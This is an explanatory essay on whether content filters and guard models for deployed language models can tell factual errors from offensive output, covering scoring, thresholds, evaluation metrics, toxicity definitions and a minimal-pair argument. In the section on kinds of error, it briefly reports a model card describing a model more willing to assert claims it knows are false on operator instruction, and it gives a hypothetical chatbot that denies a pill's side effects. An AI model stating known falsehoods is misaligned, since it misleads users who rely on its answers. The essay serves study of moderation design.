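# Whether content filters can tell factual error from offensive output in deployed language models

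## How content filters work and what it means to separate two kinds of bad output

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to what users type. Companies that offer such models to the public usually add a content filter, which is software outside the model that inspects a prompt or an answer and blocks, changes or flags it. Filters usually target insults, hate, sexual material, threats and instructions for dangerous acts. Models also produce a second kind of bad output, which is politely worded but factually wrong.

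Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay on sleep. The reply could insult the student ("You are too stupid to pass this course"), drift into an explicit description of sex, or recommend a 2019 article by Hartley and Osei in the Northern Journal of Sleep Studies, with page numbers, when neither the article nor the journal exists. The insult and the sexual passage are offensive output, meaning text that is objectionable for what it expresses or depicts. The invented article is a factual error, meaning a false statement presented as fact. More specifically, it is a fabrication, a factual error in which the model makes up a specific detail.

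Whether the filters companies deploy can separate factual error from offensive output, and whether any filter could, depends partly on how filters work and partly on what "separate" means.

### The path of one request

The student's prompt first goes through an input filter. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical arrangement (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, and "guardrail" is the industry term for a bundle of filters). The software simultaneously checks the prompt against every policy the customer has switched on. If the prompt breaks one, the user gets a preset message instead of the model's answer. Blocking a prompt at this stage also costs the customer less, because AWS charges for the check but not for the model.

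A prompt that passes goes to the model, which is itself a layer of protection. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a model may decline to write an insult even with no filter around it. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, says the adjustable filters are off by default because of the model's "inherent safety", although protections against core harms such as danger to children always stay on. A refusal and a block can look much the same to the user, but the model writes the refusal as a result of its training, while the block comes from separate software with its own settings.

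The output filter comes next. Some output filters receive the user's prompt as context for the answer, while others receive only the answer, as in the setup that *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes for a scoring system named Jev. The paper also describes a tiered arrangement that reduces the number of output checks. A prompt with a high harm score is blocked immediately. A prompt with a low score goes to the model, and Jev does not review the answer. Jev scores the answer only when the prompt's score falls in between. This arrangement makes sense if the main worry is users who ask for something harmful. But the student's request for reading on sleep would presumably score low, so the invented article would reach the student without any output check.

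Some products have more checkpoints. Microsoft adds two for agents, systems in which a model also operates other software through "tools". One checks the action and data that the agent proposes to send to a tool, and the other checks what the tool returns.

The customer's settings determine whether a filter blocks, rewrites or flags an answer after checking it. Blocking replaces the whole answer with a preset message or an error. Rewriting changes part of the answer. The output filters described in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* can edit a response before the user receives it, and Amazon's product can mask personal details with tags such as {NAME}. Flagging records the result and leaves the text unchanged. OpenAI returns scores to the developer and advises treating them as signals for the developer's own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content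 detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that a company can use before launch to see what its filter would have blocked, including text that it should have let through.

OpenAI's output scores are available only after the model has finished its answer, so a site that displays words as the model produces them will have shown any insult before it is scored.

### From text to score to decision

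Most filters contain a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built one of its moderation models by replacing the last layer of a small language model with eight small networks, one for each category of undesired content. Each network turns the same text into a single number.

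A guard model works differently. It is a language model trained to act as a content filter by labelling text safe or unsafe under a list of categories. Google's ShieldGemma team gives a clear account of the mechanism in *ShieldGemma* (2024). The guard model receives the text, one written principle (for instance, that a chatbot shall not produce hate speech) and a question: does the text violate the principle? Its reply must start with Yes or No. Language models assign a probability to every candidate for the next word, so the software can read off the probabilities of those two words and compute

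score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If Yes has probability 0.30 and No has 0.10, the score is 0.75. The full formula also has two adjustable settings, one that sharpens or flattens the contrast between the two words and one that pulls the score towards 0.5. Repeating the question with a different principle gives a score for each category.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. Under the rule in *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), the filter labels text unsafe if its score is at or above the threshold and safe otherwise. The paper suggests 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as possible settings. An answer with a score of 0.4 would be labeled unsafe at a threshold of 0.3 but safe at 0.5. A lower threshold catches more bad text but also blocks more good text.

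Thresholds often differ by category. In one version of the guard in *PGuard* (2026), the thresholds for text prompts range from 10 to 87 percent. Commercial products tend to use words instead of numbers. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a statement that the classifier marks as hate with high confidence, violence with medium confidence and insults with low confidence. At "low" filter strength, only the hate label would block the statement, while at "high" any of the three would. These names are easy to misread because a high filter strength means a low threshold.

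A filter's overall verdict usually combines its categories. OpenAI's moderation service, as described on its reference page *Moderations*, returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag that is true if any category flag is true. Adding a category to such a list can therefore add false alarms to the overall flag but not remove any.

Filters also differ in what their scores measure. Google's filters act on the probability that text is unsafe, rather than the severity of the harm. Google's guide gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability, though many people would consider the second more severe. Microsoft's filters grade content by severity, from safe to high.

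Neither kind of number measures truth. A guard model that is asked whether the student's invented article violates a principle against hate speech should give a high probability to No, which is the correct answer. A developer can add a category for misinformation. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that writes out a category and a numeric risk score, and its categories include "Misinformation and Unreliable Content" as well as violence and sexual content. Adding such a label is easier than assigning it correctly, which requires information about the world that the text of an answer may not contain.

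### Measuring a filter

The standard measures all count outputs by whether they are bad and whether the filter flags them. Recall is the share of bad outputs that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad. The table below shows an invented filter at one fixed threshold. Each row describes 1,000 outputs, and only the number of bad outputs varies between rows.

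| Bad outputs in 1,000 | Bad, flagged | Bad, passed | Good, flagged | Good, passed | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 25 | 475 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 931 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The filter is equally good in every row by recall and false positive rate. Yet with 500 bad outputs nearly every flag is right, and with 20 three flags in four are wrong. The good outputs have become so numerous that a small share of them outweighs most of the bad ones. In symbols, with *b* for the share of outputs that are bad,

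precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

For the row with 100 bad outputs this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 0.64.

Real traffic looks more like the bottom of the table than the top. When Markov and colleagues sampled OpenAI's traffic at random, 3.4 percent of samples carried any undesired label, and only 0.04 percent of sampled user prompts involved self-harm. At that rate, a million prompts would include 400 about self-harm. The invented filter would flag 320 of them along with 49,980 other prompts, so about one flag in 157 would be correct. Precision measured on a test set that is half bad text, as in the first row, is therefore a poor guide to the precision a company will get in service.

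All these figures hold for one threshold, but two further measures cover every threshold at once. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Google's machine learning lesson *Classification* gives a more useful interpretation of AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. With 100 bad outputs and 900 good ones, there are 90,000 pairs of one bad and one good output, and an AUROC of 0.9 means the bad output scores higher in 81,000 of them.

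AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) points out that random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of bad items in the test, so the baseline is 0.5 for the top row of the table and 0.02 for the bottom row. This makes categories hard to compare when a developer publishes one figure for each. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Threatening harassment may score lower because it is harder to detect, because it is rarer in the test data, or both.

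Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour precision and recall when bad items are rare, because a high AUROC can hide a large number of false alarms. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule. They prove that AUROC rises by the same amount whichever neighbouring pair of wrongly ordered items is corrected, whereas AUPRC rises more for corrections near the top of the ranking. AUPRC therefore suits cases where false alarms are a serious problem, such as when a small team reviews only the highest-scoring outputs. It is poorly suited to cases where a missed item does great damage, because the misses lie further down the ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing how well software detects insults and fabrications, which may differ greatly in frequency, because its chance level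 is 0.5 however common the bad items are. It still cannot replace precision at a realistic share of bad items, which measures how often a block is justified.

### Three senses of "separate"

With these measures the opening question splits into three, and a filter can do well on one while failing another.

In one sense, software separates the two kinds of bad output if it can tell them apart when both are present. For example, it could sort a set made up only of insults and references to invented articles, half of each. An AUROC computed between the two kinds measures this ability. Sorting them is useful because the remedies differ. A company will want to delete an insult, but a doubtful reference needs to be checked and perhaps corrected.

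Separating the two can also mean catching each kind, with high recall for both insults and invented articles, at a false positive rate that users will tolerate. A filter can sort the two perfectly and still fail at this. Suppose it gives every insult a toxicity score of 0.95 and every invented article a score of 0.01. If sound answers also score about 0.01, any threshold low enough to flag the invented articles will flag the sound answers too, and the filter is useless against fabrication. Conversely, a guard with a single label, "bad", might catch both kinds without distinguishing them. One solution is to run two checks side by side. AWS Labs' *Output Safety and Content Filtering* includes both under "content filtering", with one model that detects toxicity and another that compares statements with verified sources.

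In the remaining sense, a filter separates the two kinds if it catches one without blocking good text that resembles the other. For example, a health service might want a filter that removes made-up facts from its chatbot's answers but keeps accurate answers about sexually transmitted infections, which share much of their vocabulary with sexual passages. Likewise, a filter against insults should not remove a genuine reference just because its title is odd enough to look invented. OpenAI warns that even a model's refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the model declines to provide.

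An overall false positive rate can hide this kind of failure. In the row with 100 bad outputs, the filter wrongly flags 45 of 900 good ones. If 30 of those 900 are accurate answers about sexual health, and 27 of the 45 false positives are among them, the overall rate is still 5 percent, but the rate for the sexual health answers is 90 percent. A test for separation in this sense therefore needs to include good texts chosen because they resemble bad ones, and to measure the false positive rate on those texts separately.

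## What filters for toxic and sexual content measure

Anyone who counts false positives needs a rule for which texts are acceptable. Developers put that rule in their category definitions and their instructions for annotators, who label training examples. For toxicity, the most influential rule came from Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

### Perspective and the definition of toxicity

In 2017, Jigsaw launched Perspective API, an interface that lets other programs score comments for toxicity. A website sends a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), the project grew out of a meeting with women whom the Gamergate campaign had harassed online, and was founded on the concern that abuse drives people out of conversations. In line with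 that concern, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably cause readers to quit the discussion.

Under this definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the annotation scheme required only one of these conditions. Friendly swearing between people playing an online game is rude but doesn't make anyone leave, and a polite but very long lecture on tax law may make people leave without being rude. Neither is toxic under the published definition, but an annotator could have labelled both toxic. Because a classifier learns from labels, Perspective's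 scores follow this looser rule rather than the stricter definition its users read.

The condition that a comment makes people leave a discussion is itself doubtful. The review cites an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. The same comment can make one reader leave and another stay, so its effect on a discussion does not depend on the text alone.

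Perspective scores a sentence or short passage without the surrounding conversation or any information about the speaker or target. It scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from the published documentation.

The scores are also uncalibrated. If they were calibrated, 80 percent of comments that score 0.8 would be toxic. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of comments that was half toxic, unlike real discussions. In the test comments that Dixon and colleagues took from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.6 percent were toxic. Even if a comment scoring 0.8 had an 80 percent chance of being toxic in the half-toxic set, it would have only about a 30 percent chance on Wikipedia (odds of 4 × 0.096 / 0.904), assuming that the two sets differ only in their share of toxic comments. Readers may also disagree with the scores. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for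 a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50 percent of participants agreed with Perspective about content that it rated 90 percent likely to be toxic.

Researchers often used the toxicity score to measure other things. The review describes a test by Gervais and colleagues that compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so at least one of them was a third or lower. This is strong evidence against treating a toxicity score as a general measure of bad speech. Because a politician can be uncivil in measured language, it is only weak evidence about how well Perspective detects toxicity.

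Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) shows the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts widely used to test whether models produce toxic text. Rescoring the prompts with a later version moved about 10,000 from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. Rescoring model outputs also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM, a large public benchmark. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model.

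That matters because Perspective had become a standard instrument for judging language models. In the review, 61 papers used it to evaluate models and 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data. When one tool does both jobs, its mistakes are hard to see. If it wrongly removes harmless text about gay people from the training data, the model will not score worse for writing little about them. According to the review, Perspective did detect hate speech in real-world data better than academic classifiers did, though all performed poorly.

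The service ends on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to recompute an old score. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help with moving to a replacement.

### OpenAI's 13 categories

One possible replacement is OpenAI's moderation service, which is also free. It uses a harm taxonomy, a list of categories with definitions, instead of one broad notion of toxicity. The table gives the 13 categories and AUPRC figures from OpenAI's June 2026 document for developers, with the definitions shortened.

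| Category | What it covers | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target | 0.832 |
| Harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | 0.637 |
| Hate | Hate based on race, gender, religion or another protected trait | 0.790 |
| Hate/threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm to the group | 0.711 |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | 0.747 |
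| Illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or obtaining a weapon | 0.725 |
| Self-harm | Promotion, encouragement or depiction of self-harm | 0.841 |
| Self-harm/intent | A speaker's own current or intended self-harm | 0.826 |
| Self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it | 0.673 |
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | 0.950 |
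| Sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | 0.872 |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | 0.875 |
| Violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | 0.822 |

The document is recent, but it reports an evaluation that OpenAI ran when it released the model on 26 September 2024. The results do not cover later datasets. Differences between categories may also partly reflect how common each category is in the test data.

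Some boundaries are conventions. Hateful content about chess players counts as harassment because chess players are not a protected group. A classifier can learn such a convention from labelled examples, but one trained on other labels will appear to get it wrong. Markov and colleagues compared an early version of OpenAI's classifier with Perspective and found that each did better on labels like its own. On Jigsaw's toxic comments, Perspective had an AUPRC of 0.977 and OpenAI's classifier 0.930, although OpenAI's had no category that matched toxicity exactly. On hate as OpenAI defined it, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.797 and Perspective 0.691.

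None of the 13 categories covers falsehood. Their definitions concern what a text expresses, promotes, depicts or teaches. Instructions for shoplifting, for example, count as illicit whether or not they would work. The invented article on sleep fits none of the categories. A false statement can trigger a flag only if it fits a category for another reason, such as encouraging self-harm.

### How sexual content differs from toxicity

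Toxicity is about how a text treats people, while the sexual category is about what a text depicts and for what purpose. A tender love scene may be explicit without containing a rude word, and a sneer about someone's sex life may be toxic without being meant to arouse anyone, so a filter for one is a poor filter for the other. When Rieder and Skop studied Perspective, none of the six attributes they list as production-ready was for sexual content.

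Sexual content may also be lawful and wanted. Markov and colleagues' taxonomy treats medical and educational material as acceptable, and separates erotica about lawful acts from depictions of illegal acts and from any sexual content involving minors. OpenAI counted lawful erotica as undesired, but a publisher of adult romance could reasonably allow it. No publisher could allow sexual content involving minors. Changing only a stated age can move a passage between these two categories.

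Whether a filter should block a scene also depends on who will read it and what the operator has promised them. A school, for example, may want to block a scene that a site for adult fiction would publish. The text of the scene is not enough to settle this, but the operator knows both the readers and the promises, and can set different thresholds for different products.

OpenAI's definition of sexual content excludes sex education and wellness. Suppose a health service's chatbot explains how to use a condom, and a short story describes a couple using one. A list of forbidden words would treat the two passages alike, because both mention the same body parts and the same act. The definition separates them by purpose, which usually shows in the text, for example in the numbered steps and clinical terms of the chatbot's answer. An advice column that tells couples how to excite each other is harder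 to classify, because it belongs to wellness and may also be meant to arouse.

The AUPRC of 0.950 covers the whole category, and the document gives no separate false positive rate for health material, so the figure does not show how well the service applies the exclusion. In older research, Markov and colleagues warn that their classifier may give a higher sexual score to text containing the word "her", which a leaflet on cervical screening might use throughout.

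### Reading offence from the text alone

All of these filters rely on offensive content being identifiable from the text, perhaps with help from the operator's settings. When a filter gets a case wrong, either the text lacked the necessary information or the software failed to use it. Better training can fix only the second kind of error.

**Identity terms.** A reader can tell from the sentence alone that "I am a gay man" is harmless, but early classifiers at Jigsaw gave it a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues traced the error to the 127,820 Wikipedia comments in the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. If 9.6 percent of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58 percent (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005) of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The word was therefore good evidence of toxicity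 in the training data, even though it does not make this sentence toxic.

The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the identity terms. AUROC on a test built from such terms rose from 0.952 to 0.960, with almost no change on ordinary comments. The wider problem remained. A tutorial by TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, reports a toxicity score of 0.51 for "I am a lesbian" and 0.2 for "I am a man", so a threshold of 0.5 would block only the first. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests of five commercial moderation services. Google's flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half were harmless. In all these cases, the classifiers made errors even though the text contained enough information to classify it correctly.

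**Quotation and counterspeech.** Counterspeech answers or refutes hateful speech and often repeats the words it opposes. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful statements with replies to them. One statement calls Jews greedy by birth, and the reply traces that charge to medieval stereotypes. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 percent of the replies, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrongly flagged 8.9 percent. The margins of error were wide, at five to eight percentage points. GPT-4 missed 20 percent of the hateful statements and Perspective missed 37 percent, so GPT-4 did not wrongly flag fewer replies simply by flagging less overall.

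The researchers also asked the models whether each text used the harmful words or only mentioned them. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of replies when it had answered that question incorrectly and 4.5 percent when it had answered correctly. Most counterspeech makes its stance clear, so here too a model better at interpreting the same text would make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's taxonomy already rightly exempts hate speech that someone quotes to comment on it.

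Quoted slurs are less straightforward, because whether some people object to them depends on who is quoting. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of the affected communities whether they would report posts containing slurs, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. Posts discussing the n-word itself were more likely than other posts containing it to get a different answer depending on the author's group, while posts discussing an anti-gay slur were less likely to than other posts containing that slur.

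A sentence can be hateful without using rude words. One test sentence in *Lost in Moderation* says that a person's worth varies with the melanin in their skin. Researchers call this implicit hate, which includes stereotypes, irony and coded references. The table shows how the five services performed on two collections that contain much implicit hate, the largely machine-written ToxiGen and the human-written Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC).

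| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hate missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but only 21 percent of the hate in a collection of mostly explicit comments. Its AUROC on ToxiGen was still 0.83, which means it usually scored hateful sentences above harmless ones. Many of the misses therefore came from a threshold that was too high to catch politely worded hate. These tests predate OpenAI's current moderation model, and the other services may also have changed since.

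Lowering a threshold will not help a filter detect hate that depends on history. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes a detection system that uses a language model to supply missing background. The system still failed on a text that cheerfully alluded to the persecution of a minority, because words such as "enjoy" and "facilities" led the model to interpret it as describing a harmless scene. A reader can recognise the malice in the text only by also knowing the history.

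Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them as a term of pride or affection. The same word from an outsider may be an attack, and a short post often does not reveal who wrote it. Chance and colleagues recruited 21 annotators through groups for AI researchers and found little agreement among them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.21 for a slur against women, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word. The sample does not represent the communities as a whole, but it does show that members of the same community can reach different verdicts. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the verdicts annotators gave when they assumed the author was an outsider.

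Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran newer guard models on the same 300 posts. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. This test was partly unfair, since AllenAI built WildGuard to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Across the models, agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, but the annotators disagreed so much among themselves that no filter could have matched their majority closely.

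The researchers then told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language does not violate its policy. The model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The paper treats this as a general drop in scores rather than an improvement in telling the two uses apart, although the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses. A written rule can make a guard model more lenient, but it can't supply information about who is speaking.

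Toxicity classifiers also flag harmless words that aren't slurs. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of harmless queer slang, one classifier used to clean training data marked 7.8 percent of the examples as toxic, and another, HateBERT, marked 31.2 percent. This is probably because the classifiers apply the older, insulting sense of words now used as praise.

In most of these cases, a reader with the whole passage and enough background knowledge can therefore tell from the text whether it is offensive. The text is not enough when the verdict depends on who is speaking and to whom, or when the people concerned disagree. Output filters avoid some of this difficulty because the speaker is a model that belongs to none of the communities in question, though the difficulty returns if a user asks for a character's dialogue. Input filters face all of it. The review by Hartmann and colleagues recommends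 that any successor to Perspective take the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input, and report when they are missing. A site often has that information already and could pass it to the filter, though this would somewhat reduce its users' privacy.

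## What factual error is and why the text alone does not show it

Identifying a factual error requires both the statement and the relevant fact, but a filter that receives only the text has only the statement. Knowing who is speaking and to whom can settle whether a post is offensive, but not whether it is true.

### Kinds of factual error and their neighbours

People use "false" and "made up" for several different things. To compare them, suppose a trial of a sleeping pill ended in 2023 after enrolling 412 patients, 60 of whom dropped out because of serious side effects.

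| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A false statement presented as fact | "The trial enrolled 214 patients." |
| Fabrication | A factual error in which the model invents a particular | "Lead investigator Marta Lindqvist called the result a turning point", when nobody of that name worked on the trial. |
| Statement unsupported by a given source | A statement that the supplied source does not back up | A summary of a press release gives the number of patients as 412, but the press release contains no number. |
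| Outdated statement | A statement that used to be true | "The trial is still recruiting patients." |
| Misleading truth | A true statement that invites a false conclusion | "No patient who finished the trial had a serious side effect." |
| Knowing falsehood | A false statement from a model that can give the correct answer | A pharmacy instructs its chatbot to deny that the pill has side effects, and the chatbot does so, although the same model lists them correctly without the instruction. |
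| Disinformation request | A prompt that asks the model to write something false | "Write a news report saying that the pill killed 30 people in the trial." |

Fabrications, outdated statements and knowing falsehoods are all factual errors. An unsupported statement is not always an error, because it may be true, like the one in the table, and a misleading truth is never one. A disinformation request is a prompt, not an answer. Its wording often shows that the user wants a falsehood, whereas a user who gets an ordinary factual error did not ask for it.

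Researchers call both unsupported and false statements "hallucinations", so the difference between them is the easiest to miss, even though a statement can be one without being the other. In *Mycelium*, a comparison of tests for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish the two by what a statement is checked against. Groundedness, which they call faithfulness, is support from a given source, and factuality is agreement with what is known about the world at a given date.

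An answer can be wrong because it follows its source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes a reply from Microsoft's assistant Copilot to a question about bird flu. Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. A filter that compared the answer only with the cited article would presumably have passed it.

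Recognizing a misleading truth can require even more knowledge. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to assess a model's answers about the scientists' own papers. One answer, about the testing of a microphone array, reported that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, the source of most of the team's lessons about improving the array. The expert also noticed a problem with the order of the tests. A model developer who reviewed the same answer saw that something was missing but did not notice the ordering problem.

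To show that a model knowingly stated a falsehood, a tester needs evidence about the model as well as the fact. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, its report on how it tested the model, Anthropic said that the model was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knows to be false when an operator instructs it to and the harm seems low. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic instead reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Some of those answers may have been right, and any wrong ones would be overconfident guesses rather than knowing falsehoods.

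### NIST's separate category

The US standards agency, NIST, also treats false output as a separate risk. Its voluntary generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024) lists 12 risks. One is "confabulation", which NIST defines as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. Hateful content falls under a different risk, together with dangerous and violent content. Obscene, degrading and abusive content has its own category, but NIST words it for imagery, so sexual text has no clear place. Disinformation campaigns fall under "information integrity", which also covers falsehoods that spread because a model confabulated them.

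NIST lists the qualities of trustworthy AI that each risk threatens. It lists "valid and reliable" for confabulation but not for hateful or obscene content. In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could classify confabulation as a technical malfunction and obscene content as misuse by people. That distinction is a good reason for a company to give the two problems to different teams, but it is not evidence that software can detect confabulation.

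NIST's category is also wider than factual error. It includes answers that depart from the prompt or contradict something the model wrote earlier in the conversation. Software can in principle find such a contradiction by reading the conversation, but most factual errors do not contradict anything in it.

### The argument from a minimal pair

A minimal pair is a pair of sentences that differ in a single element. Here is one about the sleeping pill:

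- The trial enrolled 412 patients, who fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average.
- The trial enrolled 214 patients, who fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average.

If the rest is correct, the sentence with 412 is true and the sentence with 214 is false. They share their grammar, tone and vocabulary, and both numbers are plausible for a drug trial. The argument that text alone cannot settle truth has two premises and a conclusion:

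1. A filter that receives only the text must treat two texts alike if they differ in no feature relevant to its decision.
2. A true sentence and a false one can differ only in a number or a name, and neither version need look more false than the other.
3. So a filter without knowledge of the world cannot settle which of the two is true.

A filter could score sentences with 412 and 214 differently, but this would not help it detect errors. If it gives every sentence with 214 a higher error score than the matching sentence with 412, the scores are correct for this trial but wrong for a trial that enrolled 214 patients. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of trials of each size and includes both sentences about each trial. True and false sentences then receive the same mix of scores, so the filter's AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

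A sentence can become false without any change in its wording. In May 2025 ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that "Pope Francis is the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church". This had been true in March, but Francis died on 21 April. A text filter with no information about the date or the papacy would have to give the sentence the same score in both months.

Although text cannot settle truth in general, it sometimes contains evidence of error. A sentence about a trial with 412.5 patients must be wrong, and Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died. But most errors probably lack such clues. NIST explains that language models write by predicting the next word from statistical patterns in their training text. A model that lacks the number of patients in a trial will therefore tend to supply a plausible number.

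In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) come close to testing the argument. They had GPT-4o insert errors of 11 kinds into correct outputs. Some errors conflicted with the prompt or source, and others only with facts about the world. They trained a detector on the results and tested it on 2,248 examples, half of which contained an error. The detector told faulty outputs from correct ones 89 percent of the time, but its F1 score was only 35.9 out of 100 for simple factual recall errors and 26.9 for errors such as confusing two people or periods.

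The detector often labelled these factual errors as "no hallucination", which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of background knowledge. Their example of a recall error is a text that lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as pre-trained language models. TF-IDF is actually a formula for weighting words, but a reader who has never heard of it has no reason to doubt the list. A shortage of training examples is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers used about 9,000 for each factual category and only 2,500 to 5,000 for each of the others. The low F1 scores somewhat overstate the failure, since they also count cases where the detector found an error but assigned it to the other factual category.

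Offensive and acceptable texts can also differ by a single detail, such as the age stated in a sexual passage. A filter can read that age in the passage, but it cannot tell from a sentence saying that 214 patients enrolled whether that many actually did. Recognizing coded hate does require background knowledge, but a modest amount of history and slang covers many cases, whereas checking each new factual sentence may require a different fact.

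### The objection that a guard model has knowledge

The strongest objection is that many filters contain knowledge of the world. A guard model is a language model, trained on vast amounts of text before it learns to label harms. If news reports about the sleeping pill often gave the number 412, the guard may have learned it and could flag 214 without looking anything up.

That is correct, so the minimal-pair argument does not rule out a guard model that catches errors. It does imply that such a guard can catch errors only where it has learned the relevant facts, and how much it has learned depends on the kind of fact.

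A guard should do well on facts that many texts repeat. For example, it can flag the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia without outside help. But the answering model is least likely to get such facts wrong, because it learned from much the same text. On such facts, a guard may be most useful against falsehoods told knowingly, such as the pharmacy's denial of well-known side effects.

Rare facts are harder to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. They argue that models without search have become more accurate mostly because they store more facts, and much less because they have got better at detecting which facts they lack. If so, a guard that never learned the number of patients in a trial may not reliably detect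 that it lacks the number, and may pass the wrong figure, 214, or flag the correct one, 412. A larger guard would store more rare facts, but the company would have to pay to run it on every answer.

A guard can pass false statements and flag true ones when the facts have changed since its training. Suppose a company trained its guard in early 2025 and did not update it. After Leo XIV's election that May, the guard would pass the statement that Francis is pope and might flag the correct answer. Retraining would fix this case, but the next election or resignation would create another.

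A content filter cannot rely on its training to check private facts. A customer's delivery date, a hospital's rota and the results of an unpublished trial should not be in any public model's training text. If a shop's chatbot promises delivery on Tuesday and the order is due on Friday, the filter needs access to the order to detect the error, and using a larger model would not help.

Yona and colleagues also cite formal proofs that no computable model can verify every truth, but a guard will lack relevant facts long before that limit matters. A company can connect the guard to a search engine or to the company's records, so that it checks claims against evidence instead of judging the text alone.

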